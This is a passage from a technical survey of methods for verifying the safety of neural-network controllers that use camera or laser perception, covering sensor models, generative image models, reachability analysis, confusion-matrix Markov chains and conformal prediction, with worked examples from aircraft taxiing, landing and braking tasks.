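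A contract could allow occasional bad estimates. Engineers might prove, for example, that the machine stays safe if no more than two estimates in a row fall outside the set. The weakest assumptions of Păsăreanu and colleagues already allow this, because they apply to whole sequences of estimates. Engineers would still need evidence that long runs of bad estimates do not occur. Testers could not treat the errors as independent, because glare or fog can spoil many consecutive images.

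Watson and colleagues also object that a contract doesn't measure how dangerous a network is when it violates the contract. The theorem covers neither a network that violates its contract once a year nor one that violates it every minute. Their own method calculates the probability of an accident, using separate error rates for bright and dark conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that no accident can happen.

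## The view that the sensor can be modelled and the whole loop verified

A perception contract leaves part of the argument to testing, because nobody can prove that a real camera meets it. Some researchers therefore put a model of the camera inside the proof. Let $G(x, z)$ be the image the model produces in state $x$, where $z$ is a short list of numbers representing everything else that affects the image. The controller then becomes $g(G(x, z))$, a function of the state and a few extra inputs, so tools for state-based controllers can analyze it.

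Modelling the sensor works even for controllers that turn an image directly into a command, which produce no state estimate whose error a contract could limit. It also covers every position in a range, while testers can take only a finite number of pictures. If a lane marking moves from one pixel to the next between two test positions, the network's output may jump there and the tests would miss it. A contract has to allow for the worst permitted error at every step, whereas a model gives the errors at each position, so the proof can account for errors that cancel out along the way.

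The proof carries over to the real machine if the model is rich enough:

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ and } e \in E' \text{ there is a } z \in Z \text{ with } g(G(x, z)) = g(h(x, e))$$

Here $Z$ is the range of $z$ that the proof covers. For the same state, the model only has to be able to produce some image that leads to the same command as the real image, even if the two images differ. This condition replaces conformance, but nobody has proved it for a real camera either, which is the main objection to the approach.

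### Why a limit on pixel changes is a poor substitute

Many verification tools for image networks need no camera model. They start from one picture and prove that the output hardly changes as long as no pixel changes by more than, say, 3% of the range from black to white. But small changes in the world don't change images in this way.

A lane line might appear as one white pixel in a row of black ones. If the vehicle moves sideways enough to shift the line by one pixel, that pixel turns black and its neighbour turns white. A 3% limit on the change in each pixel's brightness excludes the new image. The smallest limit that includes it is 100%, which allows every possible image, including those with no line or five lines. No useful property of a lane detector holds for all possible images.

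Changes in light cause the opposite problem. If the whole scene gets 10% darker, a 10% limit on the change in each pixel's brightness covers it. But the same limit also covers every picture in which each pixel changes separately by up to 10%. Some of these pictures contain patterns that an attacker could design to fool the network, and the proof may fail because of them even though no change in light would produce them. Fog lowers the contrast of distant objects more than near ones, so pixels change by different amounts, but a single number for the fog's density may describe most of the effect.

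It therefore makes more sense to describe a change by its cause, such as position, angle or fog density, and to use a model to compute the pixels.

### A pinhole camera written as a neural network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled the sensor and verified the whole loop for an aircraft that lands by camera. They treated the camera as an ideal pinhole, so a point $X$ metres to the side and $D$ metres ahead appears $fX/D$ from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length. With their focal length of 400 mm, a runway edge 20 m to the side appears 8 mm from the centre when it is 1,000 m ahead and 16 mm when it is 500 m ahead.

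One method represents the camera as a ReLU network so that an existing verification tool can analyze the camera and the controller together. ReLU networks can compute only piecewise linear functions, and the division by distance in the camera's projection is not piecewise linear. The method therefore changes coordinates. It describes the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$, plus the combination $\zeta_5 = \zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3$, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch angle. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which a different part of the method handles.

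The camera network now only has to find out which pixels the runway edge passes through:

1. For each of the four sides of a pixel, it computes four numbers that are linear in the new coordinates. Their signs show whether the ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the pixel's side, and the reverse.
2. It compares the signs. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign if $|a + b| = |a| + |b|$, and ReLUs can compute an absolute value because $|a| = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a)$.
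3. It sets the pixel to 1 if the runway edge crosses any of its four sides, and to 0 otherwise.

This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 for two edges in a 16-by-16-pixel image. The network needs no training because all its weights follow from the geometry.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry then divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and worked out how much the command could vary within each cube without the aircraft entering an unsafe region. This took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. A verification tool then checked that the camera and controller together stay within the limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all the cubes would take about 86 hours.

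The controller passed, but the property concerns only one unsafe region, and the check of the aircraft's motion covered only 2 seconds, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The modelled world is two white lines on a black background, without haze, shadows or other markings. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also name the lack of image noise as a limitation. The camera model is exact within this world, however, and they criticise learned models and contracts for being tested only on samples.

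### Positions that give the same image

As a camera moves, its digital image changes only when some feature crosses from one pixel into another. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this to avoid analyzing the inside of the network.

They represent a scene as a set of coloured triangles. For a camera at $(x_p, y_p, z_p)$ looking along the negative $z$-axis, a corner at $(x_0, y_0, z_0)$ falls in pixel column $a$ if

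$$a \ \le\ \frac{f\,(x_0 - x_p)}{w\,(z_p - z_0)} \ <\ a + 1$$

where $w$ is the width of a pixel. Multiplying by the distance $z_p - z_0$ turns this into linear inequalities in the camera's position. The inequalities for all visible corners, rows as well as columns, together describe a region of positions from which the camera takes exactly the same picture. (Triangles that are partly out of view need some extra conditions.)

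The controller gives the same command everywhere in such a region, so one run of the network is enough. The algorithm moves the whole region by that command, checks whether it hits an obstacle on the way, splits the result into new regions of equal images, and repeats. It always finishes because the vehicle must move forward at least a fixed distance at each step. Bak and Tran got a similar effect for ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs. Here the rounding comes from the pixels, and the number of images stays manageable because the algorithm considers only those the scene can produce.

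Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that follows a road between obstacles. Its network takes 49-by-49-pixel colour images and chooses between left, right and straight ahead. The scenes contained between 16 and 286 triangles. The drone usually started within a 1 cm cube and had to fly about 9.5 m.

The basic algorithm timed out after 30 minutes in nine of 18 tests. A second version, which merges regions that lead to the same command and then checks whether any collision it finds is real, settled all 18. For one safety proof in the most complex scene, however, Habeeb and colleagues had to shrink the starting region to a quarter of a cubic centimetre. The fastest safety proof with either version took 54 seconds. At that speed, checking a cubic metre of starting positions one cubic centimetre at a time would take 625 days.

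The method also helps find faults. In seven of nine unsafe scenes, random simulation found no collision in 30 minutes, while a search based on these regions found one within 12 minutes. In the other two scenes, collisions were common, and random simulation found more of them than the search did.

### Interval images and tiles

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of steps. To address this, Habeeb and colleagues suggest *interval images*, which give each pixel a lowest and a highest value. One interval image can cover all the pictures from a large region, but the verifier must then compute the network's output for ranges of pixel values, because a single run of the network is no longer enough.

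Interval images do not record how pixels are related. If the white line from the earlier example may be in any of three columns, the interval image lets each of the three be anything from black to white, so it includes pictures with no line and pictures with three lines. Unlike an ordinary limit on pixel changes, these ranges come from the scene, so all pixels the line cannot reach stay fixed. Smaller regions also give tighter ranges.

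In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) use ranges of this kind to bound the error of a perception network. They divide the possible states into small *tiles*. For each tile, they use a known model of the sensor to find ranges that contain every input the network could receive there, then compute the range of the network's estimates.

Suppose a tile covers positions from 1.0 to 1.1 m from the lane centre, and the network's estimates for it lie between 0.9 and 1.3 m. The error anywhere in the tile is then at most 0.3 m. Doing this for every tile gives a proved error bound that varies with the state. A perception contract lacks such a bound, so the two approaches can work together. The bound holds only for the modelled sensor, and it requires a formula for how the sensor turns states into inputs.

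### Moving parts of a picture

Estornell and colleagues keep some of the relations that interval images lose. They treat a scene as cut-out objects on a background, each with its own picture and a *mask* that shows how much each pixel belongs to the object. Rules then move the cut-outs according to the state. In Acrobot, a standard control task with two linked arms, the first arm's picture rotates by the first joint angle. The second arm's picture rotates by its own angle and moves with the end of the first arm.

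For a range of angles, an existing tool called DeepG finds two straight-line bounds for each pixel, each a linear function of the angle. As the angle goes from 40 to 45 degrees, the arm may leave one pixel and enter another, and the bounds can show that the first gets lighter while the second gets darker. An interval image would treat both as free. The method then blends the objects into one picture. With a single object it computes

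$$Y = (1 - \alpha)\,Y_0 + \alpha\, Y_1$$

for each pixel, where $Y_0$ is the background, $Y_1$ the moved object and $\alpha$ the moved mask. A second tool, CROWN, carries the bounds through this formula, the controller and the dynamics. The result is a box that contains every state the system can reach one step later.

The tests used a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, each with a controller of six fully connected layers. The largest images had 100 by 100 colour pixels, or 30,000 numbers. The boxes always contained the states reached in simulation and stayed useful for several steps, but they grew with each step and were looser for larger images.

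These tasks suit the method because their simulators draw flat shapes on a plain background. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees that the simulation matches reality. Their definition of a transformation allows changes in brightness and contrast, but the published analysis uses only movements. A model made of flat cut-outs can't easily represent a shadow falling across an object or an object turning to show another side.

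### A network that learns to draw the runway

A geometric model contains only what somebody wrote into it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, instead train a network to generate the images. They use the taxiing task from the previous section, with a smaller network, a runway 20 m wide and a camera on the right wing.

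They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator at random positions and headings along 200 m of one runway. They cropped each image, reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and shifted its brightness so that the average pixel was 0.5. They then trained a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given position and heading. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

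The same position and heading can produce many different images, because the aircraft may be anywhere along the runway and a dash of the centre line may or may not be in view. Katz and colleagues therefore gave the generator two further inputs, which they call *latent variables* and which took random values between −1 and 1 during training. They did not assign meanings to these inputs, but intended them to come to represent such differences.

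The first generator was too complex for the verification tools, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its output. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs (position, heading and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels. The verification divides positions and headings into 16,384 cells and follows the aircraft from cell to cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS. It uses the range of steering angles that the joined network can produce in a cell with any latent values, instead of a set of advisories. It then marks the cells that are off the runway and keeps marking cells from which the aircraft can reach a marked cell, until there are no more to mark.

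The unmarked cells are safe for an unlimited time. The latent variables may take any values at each step, so the proof also covers every order in which dashes could appear and disappear.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells are mostly near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Nine simulated runs looked similar whether the controller received simulator images or generated ones.

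### What the recall figure shows

Katz and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To find out how much this leaves out, they use a verification tool to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image, measured by Euclidean distance between pixel values. They then calculate *recall*, the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit.

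The measure can expose a bad generator. Katz and colleagues also trained a second simplified generator, by competition instead of copying. It produced only views between the dashes, and its recall was clearly worse. A proof based on it would not have covered how the controller reacts to a dash, even though each of its images might look plausible.

But good recall doesn't establish the condition at the start of this section. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel changes from white to black, or that all 128 pixels change by about 9%. Either change might alter the steering command, and the distance doesn't show whether it does. The theorem applies to generated images, so it doesn't cover a training image that is only close to one. Verifying the controller for all images within the measured distance of a generated one would close this gap. Katz and colleagues propose, as future work,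 combining the generator with pixel noise. That would bring back many of the excess images that pixel limits allow and the generator was meant to remove.

The choice of images matters even more. The published recall is measured on the same images that trained the generator, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones. The training images all come from one simulator and one stretch of runway, and the authors leave other weather and times of day to later work. Even a recall of 100% wouldn't rule out the controller failing in rain.

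The range of the latent variables also affects what the theorem covers. After their first results, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced faulty images near the ends of the range, so they limited the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. They report that this hardly changed recall. Unrealistic images in the model do not invalidate the guarantee, but they can make a proof fail because of inputs the real sensor would not produce, so researchers always have a reason to narrow the range.

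A more direct test of the condition is to check whether the controller's command for a new real image lies in the range that the proof allowed for that state. This test ignores differences in the image that don't affect the command. Like any test on samples, passing it would support the condition without proving it.

### Verifying several steps at once

Even within the model, verification can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, attribute this to two kinds of overestimate.

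One overestimate arises within a single step. Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 m to the right of the lane centre, and the controller halves that distance. The car ends up between 0 and 0.5 m to the right. The method of Katz and colleagues first computes the range of corrections, 0 to 0.5 m, and then pairs every correction with every position. The resulting range, from 0.5 m left to 1 m right, is three times the true width because it includes impossible pairings, such as a car at 0 m receiving the correction meant for a car at 1 m.

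The other comes from rounding to whole cells after each step. In an emergency braking task, Cai and colleagues use cells 0.6 m long, with a new command every 0.05 seconds. A car that is almost standing still moves less than 2 cm in that time, but if any part of its cell reaches the neighbouring cell, the analysis has to treat the whole neighbour as reachable. After a hundred steps, or five seconds, the analysis treats a nearly stationary car as able to move 60 m and hit the obstacle. When they analysed one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove a single cell safe.

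They reduce the first error by including the equations of motion in the network, so that the tool can track how the command depends on the state. They reduce the second by *unrolling*, or joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one long network and rounding only at the end. In the taxiing task, the region where the aircraft eventually settles shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 240 with two steps unrolled. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the two-step version could.

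The braking task uses images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and looked for unsafe ones with 5,000 simulations per cell. For a convolutional network, the results depended strongly on how often the controller acts:

| Commands per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Two steps | Three steps | Undecided after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
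| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

Slower control is slightly less safe, but it is much easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. An engineer who picked the control rate with the largest proved area would therefore pick a less safe controller.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* found the same effect in the taxiing task. The share of cells that its fixed-rate analysis could verify fell from 90% at one command per second to 76% at ten and to zero at a hundred. The paper's second analysis assumes that the controller acts continuously. In the area around each cell, it replaces the generator and controller with a linear formula plus an error term, so that standard tools for differential equations can compute the motion. This analysis verified 84%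 of the cells.

That result depends on the error terms, which the method estimates by comparing the formula with the network. Attempts to prove that the terms were large enough timed out or crashed for about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour limit. In a few of the other cells, the network exceeded the bound by about 5%. Widening all the error terms by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, but most cells still lacked a proof that the formula contains the network's behaviour.

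### Fewer latent variables, or none

Every latent variable makes the verification harder, and unrolling adds a new set for each step. The braking generator has four latent variables. According to the published architecture, they follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts any one variable in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers changes in the image due to distance, but almost none of the other variation in the scene that the generator can produce.

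Geng and colleagues, whose image-to-action controllers appeared in the first section, leave out latent variables. Their *deterministic world model* is a network that returns exactly one image for each state, so the verifier has only the state variables to divide. Their *action-guided* splitting uses the controller's actions to choose where to divide them. It splits a set of states that lead to very different actions, because treating the set as one would pair some states with actions that belong to others, as in the lane example. A set can stay whole if all its states lead to nearly the same action.

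Modelling the sensor with a single image per state is reasonable if the surroundings hardly change. If they do change, the model can at best show a typical view, and the proof doesn't account for the difference between that view and the real one. This error must be bounded separately, as it must be with a perception contract. A generator with latent variables can in principle include changes in light and weather, but only those that occur in its training images and fall within the range the proof covers.

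### How far the methods scale

| Work | Task | Image | Networks | What the analysis established | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Landing | 16 × 16, black and white | 34,816 ReLUs for the camera, two layers of 128 for the controller | Aircraft avoids one unsafe region | 76 s per cube, plus up to 7,000 s per limit tried |
| Habeeb and colleagues | Drone on a road | 49 × 49, colour | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | No collision from a start region of at most 1 cm³ | 54 s to 40 min per proof |
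| Estornell and colleagues | Pendulum, cart-pole, Acrobot | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Six layers | Bounds on the motion for several steps | 4 to 26 s to bound the largest images |
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | Four hidden layers of 256, plus a small controller | Aircraft stays on the runway, without time limit | Not reported |
| Cai and colleagues | Taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | The same, two steps unrolled | The same, with a smaller final region | 3,955 machine-hours |
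| Cai and colleagues | Braking | 32 × 32, colour | 22 convolutional and two attention layers, three steps unrolled | 5,707 of 10,000 cells safe | 3,609 machine-hours |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the methods prove different things on different computers, but they show that the number of pixels is only part of the problem. When Estornell and colleagues increased the number of pixels 100-fold, from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100, the time to bound an image rose by a factor of between 7 and 36. Unrolling a second step in the taxiing task increased the analysis time from 51 to 3,955 machine-hours.

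The number of state variables is a harder limit for methods that divide the states into cells. Two variables with 128 divisions each give 16,384 cells, so 51 hours is about 11 seconds per cell. The prototype ACAS Xu networks have five continuous inputs. Dividing each of these in the same way would give 34 billion cells, which would take a single machine about 12,000 years at the same speed. Coarser or uneven cells would reduce the time, as would using many machines, but Cai and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially beyond two dimensions.

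Collision avoidance would also need larger images than those in the table, which are at most 100 pixels across. An aircraft with a wingspan of 11 m, seen head-on from 3 nautical miles away, is about 0.11 degrees wide. If a camera covers 60 degrees, its image has to be about 530 pixels across for the aircraft to be even one pixel wide.

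## The view that only a probability of safety can be guaranteed

Perception contracts and sensor models both lead to a claim about every image the camera could take. Many researchers doubt that such a claim can ever hold for a perception network, and prefer to ask how likely the machine is to stay safe.

A worst-case safety proof fails for the taxiing network TaxiNet. Its test images include 1,972 from an aircraft pointing to the right, and for 211 of these the network returned a heading to the left. The proof has to allow for this mistake at every step, in which case the controller could keep turning right until the aircraft passed its heading limit. The proof would still fail if a developer improved the network so much that the mistake occurred once in a million images.

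A probability of safety would reflect the improvement. It would also account for recovery, because one wrong turn does little harm if the next few estimates are right. Tests can also support such a claim. Engineers can only estimate conformance from samples, so it seems more honest to state the probability and work out what it means for the whole closed loop.

The result has the form "with 95% confidence, the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps is at most $p$". The probability refers to future runs of the machine, while the confidence level accounts for the chance that the test images were unusually easy.

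### From counted mistakes to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and TaxiNet with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the network returns each estimate for each true state. They divide the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three. The counts for heading are:

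| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives $\alpha(x, y)$, the estimated probability that perception returns $y$ in state $x$. For instance, the network recognises a straight heading with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. The chance of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ in one step is then

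$$P(x, x') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(x,\,g(y)) = x'} \alpha(x, y)$$

The sum covers all estimates for which the controller's command takes the aircraft from $x$ to $x'$. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Its size depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the size of the network.

Suppose a simplified controller uses only the estimated heading, going straight when the estimate is straight and otherwise turning one range in the opposite direction. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network returns "left" with probability 0.304, and the controller turns the aircraft right. From there, another "left" estimate, with probability 0.107, turns it past the limit. The chance of failing in the first two steps is therefore 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3%. Following all three headings through the chain gives a failure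 probability of about 10% after four steps and 65% after 30.

In this example, the network's most frequent mistake is returning "left" for a straight heading. This mistake cannot cause a failure by itself, but it is dangerous because it puts the aircraft in a state where the network performs poorly. The network's overall accuracy, 70% here, doesn't show this.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the position, and calculate the probabilities with PRISM. PRISM is a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that computes the exact chance of reaching a given state in such a chain without simulating individual runs. They use it to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or exceed its heading limit. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second on a laptop to cover 30 steps. They consider a short period sufficient because a separate planner sets waypoints along the taxiway and the system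 only steers from one to the next.

### How certain the taxiing results are

The counts come from a sample, so the probabilities in the chain are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use a second tool, FACT, which uses the counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of failure. In their chart for a period of four steps, the intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% lie below roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far.

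FACT could not handle more than four steps within two hours. The published probabilities for up to 30 steps therefore have no confidence intervals, although errors in the estimated probabilities can add up more over a longer run.

The intervals also leave out any type of mistake that didn't occur in the test images. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the analysis treats this mistake as impossible. But if the true rate were 0.14%, or about one in 700, 5% of samples that size would still contain no such mistake. For a system that has to be very safe, rare mistakes could make up most of the risk.

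Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples and that their distribution does not change after testing. They also treat errors in position and heading as unrelated, to keep the chain simple. Boeing, which is developing the system, was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. It began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices. That seems a sensible use of the numbers at this stage.

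### Pedestrians and other objects

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies the same idea to a car approaching a place on the pavement where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before that place if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the controller treats the classifier's latest label as true. Badithela and colleagues build a separate Markov chain for each of the three situations, because the true situation stays the same while the car approaches.

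Developers of safety-critical classifiers usually favour high *recall*, which here means missing as few pedestrians as possible. Badithela and colleagues argue that this is not always the best way to meet the whole system's requirements. A classifier tuned this way raises more false alarms, and a car that stops in the road because it mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian also breaks a requirement.

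An ordinary confusion matrix suits a classifier that labels one known object, but an object detector also has to find the objects, which may be easier at some distances than at others. Mitra and colleagues describe a later version by Badithela and colleagues that adapts the matrix in two ways. A *distance-parameterized* matrix keeps separate counts for different distances. A *proposition-labeled* matrix groups its counts by statements relevant to the controller, such as "there is a pedestrian". With either matrix, the chain can use error rates that fit the car's situation.

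The calculation can also be done in reverse. According to Mitra and colleagues, a tool called PACTI takes the required probability of safety and derives the error rates that perception is allowed to have, as a proposition-labeled matrix. This matrix is a perception contract that allows occasional violations.

The method also applies to sensors other than cameras. Watson and colleagues analysed a simulated race car that estimates its position from 21 laser distances. If the car had at least a 90% chance of starting well placed, its chance of hitting the edge or running out of time was at most 34% over four left turns, 7% over four right turns, and zero to two decimal places over four straight sections. A developer would know from this to work on left turns first.

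### Conformal prediction

A confusion matrix requires a finite list of states, so engineers have to divide distances and angles into ranges. *Conformal prediction* works directly with measured errors. It turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution.

Testers run the network on $n$ images that it did not see in training and record the error $s_i$ for each, for instance the distance in metres between the estimate and the true position. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. To get a bound $q$ that holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ (here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a miss, not the matrix above), they take the $k$-th smallest error, where

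$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and a target of 95%, $k$ is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest error. For 99% it is the largest error. For 99.9%, $k$ would be 100, and 99 images are not enough to give any bound.

If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n + 1$ errors, then it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1 - \alpha$.

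The proof's assumption follows from *exchangeability*, which means that the errors would be just as likely in any other order. Independent images from a fixed distribution are exchangeable. The rule gives no guarantee when exchangeability fails, as it does if the images are collected in summer for a system that will operate in winter.

The rule also works for classifiers. The error can be one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, and the output is then the set of all classes that the bound does not rule out. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such sets for a simulated robot on a taxiway and let it take only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set. They set aside 825 of their 5,500 images (15%) for calibration. With 825 errors, a 99.5% bound is the fourth-largest error, so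 the bound depends on only a few images.

The stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets testers could have collected. If they use 99 images and take the largest error as the bound, about 37% of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 99% of future errors. Testers need 299 images to be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 99% of future errors.

### Using the bound in a safety proof

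A conformal bound can take the place of the number that the earlier proofs left open. In the braking example, the threshold of 45 m was safe if readings were never more than 3 m too long. If 3 m is a conformal bound, the same proof covers every run in which no reading exceeds it. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{the run is safe}) \ \ge\ \Pr(\text{no error in the run exceeds } q)$$

The proof about the controller is unchanged and still shows that the system is safe if the perception error stays within a bound. The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that the error stays within that bound, and all the uncertainty is in this second probability. The probability of safety may be much higher, because many errors above the bound do no harm.

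In the same way, the bound can replace $\varepsilon$ in the barrier conditions and serve as the error bound in the reachability proofs described earlier. Scarbro and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with combining barrier functions with conformal bounds that hold throughout a run.

A single bound for all states has the same drawback here as in a perception contract. TaxiNet returned the wrong heading for 4% of the images with a left heading and 48% of those with a right heading, so one bound would suit neither case. Waite and colleagues (2025) let the bound vary with the state, which makes the safety guarantees tighter, according to Scarbro and colleagues. This requires more data, because each group of states with its own bound needs separate calibration images, at least 99 of them for a 99% bound.

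### Sixty steps in a row

A bound that holds with probability 0.99 for one image promises much less for a whole run. Suppose that a run has 60 steps, or six seconds at ten images per second, and that an error exceeds the bound at each step with probability 0.01. The chance that a run has no such miss depends on how the misses are spread over the runs:

| Spread of the misses | Runs without a miss |
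|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 40% |
| Independent at each step | 55% |
| All in the same 1% of runs | 99% |

The first figure, $1 - 60 \times 0.01$, is the *union bound*, and the per-step probability guarantees nothing higher. The second, $0.99^{60}$, assumes that successive errors are independent. Glare or fog affects many images in a row, so misses probably cluster and the true figure probably lies between 55% and 99%, but claiming that range requires data on how the errors cluster.

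Making each step more reliable takes a lot of calibration data. Guaranteeing 99% for the run through the union bound requires each step to be covered with probability 0.99983, which takes at least 5,999 calibration errors for that step.

It is better to calibrate on whole runs. Testers record complete runs of 60 steps, keep only the largest error of each, and apply the quantile rule to these maxima:

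$$S_i = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 60} s_{i,t}$$

With 99 runs, the largest $S_i$ bounds the error at all 60 steps of a new run simultaneously, with probability at least 0.99. The errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

A drawback is that 99 runs contain 5,940 images with known true states but supply only 99 numbers. For 95% confidence in the 99% figure, testers need 299 runs, or 17,940 images. The bound is also larger than a per-step bound, because it has to cover the worst moment of almost every run. It covers only 60 steps, and a bound for an hour at ten images per second requires calibration runs of 36,000 steps each. No method of this kind guarantees safety for unlimited time, as an invariant set does. Scarbro and colleagues note that for many systems, including the taxiing one, the probability of an eventual failure is often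 one.

### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability is hard to achieve in a closed loop, because the controller influences which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues first calibrate on data from an agent that chooses its actions at random. Once the agent restricts its actions according to the calibrated sets, it visits different states, where the errors may be larger. They suggest collecting new data with the new controller, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. They also leave to future work a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run with imperfect perception.

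This problem doesn't arise if the controller is fixed before calibration and the bound is used only in an offline proof. Testers can then record runs with the final controller, but they could instead count the failures in those runs. If none of 299 runs fails, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, without an error bound or proof.

The bound still gives engineers more information than the count. It shows how close perception came to the limit in runs that ended safely, and it lets them calculate a new safety margin. They can also measure perception errors while a human drives, without risking a collision. But a human takes the vehicle through different states than the controller would, so the original problem returns.

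### Errors that last

Clustering helped in the 60-step example because the proof needed every step to be free of misses, but it does harm when a design relies on a later image to catch a pedestrian that an earlier one missed. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of images and the car has three chances to see the pedestrian in time.

| The car stops if the detector finds the pedestrian in | Independent errors | The same result in all three images |
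|---|---|---|
| all three images | 85.7% | 95% |
| at least one image | 99.99% | 95% |

If one detection is enough, the car would fail about once in 8,000 encounters when the detector's errors are independent. With the same confusion matrix, it would fail once in 20 if the detector misses certain pedestrians every time, such as those in dark clothing.

The Markov chains above draw a new error at each step that, given the true state, is independent of earlier errors. This assumption is favourable wherever safety depends on a later estimate correcting an earlier one. TCAS bearing errors persist from one reply to the next, so they would also violate this assumption. One remedy is to include the lasting cause of the errors, such as the light, in the chain.

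### An average over conditions

Critics of these methods object that the probability is an average over the calibration data, while each flight takes place in particular conditions. Watson and colleagues show how much this can matter by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and building a separate chain for each. Each run has two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

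| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all images, as the original analysis did. The resulting failure probability, near 0.3, is roughly right as an average. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark, and if 57% of runs took place entirely in the dark and the rest in bright light, about 33% would fail. But a figure near 0.3 is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a night, so an airport that relied on it and operated the system only at night would have underestimated the risk of failure.

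Păsăreanu and colleagues accept the description and call their result an "average-case" analysis. They consider it useful because it shows whether the system is at least safe on average.

Watson and colleagues offer a stronger reply, which is to state a probability for each condition. They also cover changes that nobody can predict. They look for a requirement on the aircraft's likely position that, if it holds before a stretch of any kind, also holds afterwards in the runs that have not failed. If every stretch that begins this way has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, then $k$ stretches in any order have at most

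$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, ten stretches have at most a 26% chance of failure. This calculation allows the weather or the light to change between stretches in the worst possible order, and treats only the perception errors within each stretch as random. Given a tolerable risk, the same calculation can find the starting positions that keep the aircraft within it.

Splitting the data helps only with conditions that were recorded. Two dark images can still differ in rain, reflections or the state of the runway lights, and the probability for darkness is an average over these differences. Each further split leaves fewer images per group, which widens the confidence intervals. If a condition is missing from the data, it has no estimated probability, and the guarantee does not cover flights in it. Even in bright light, a 3% chance of failure in 40 steps is far above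 any rate that aviation would accept.

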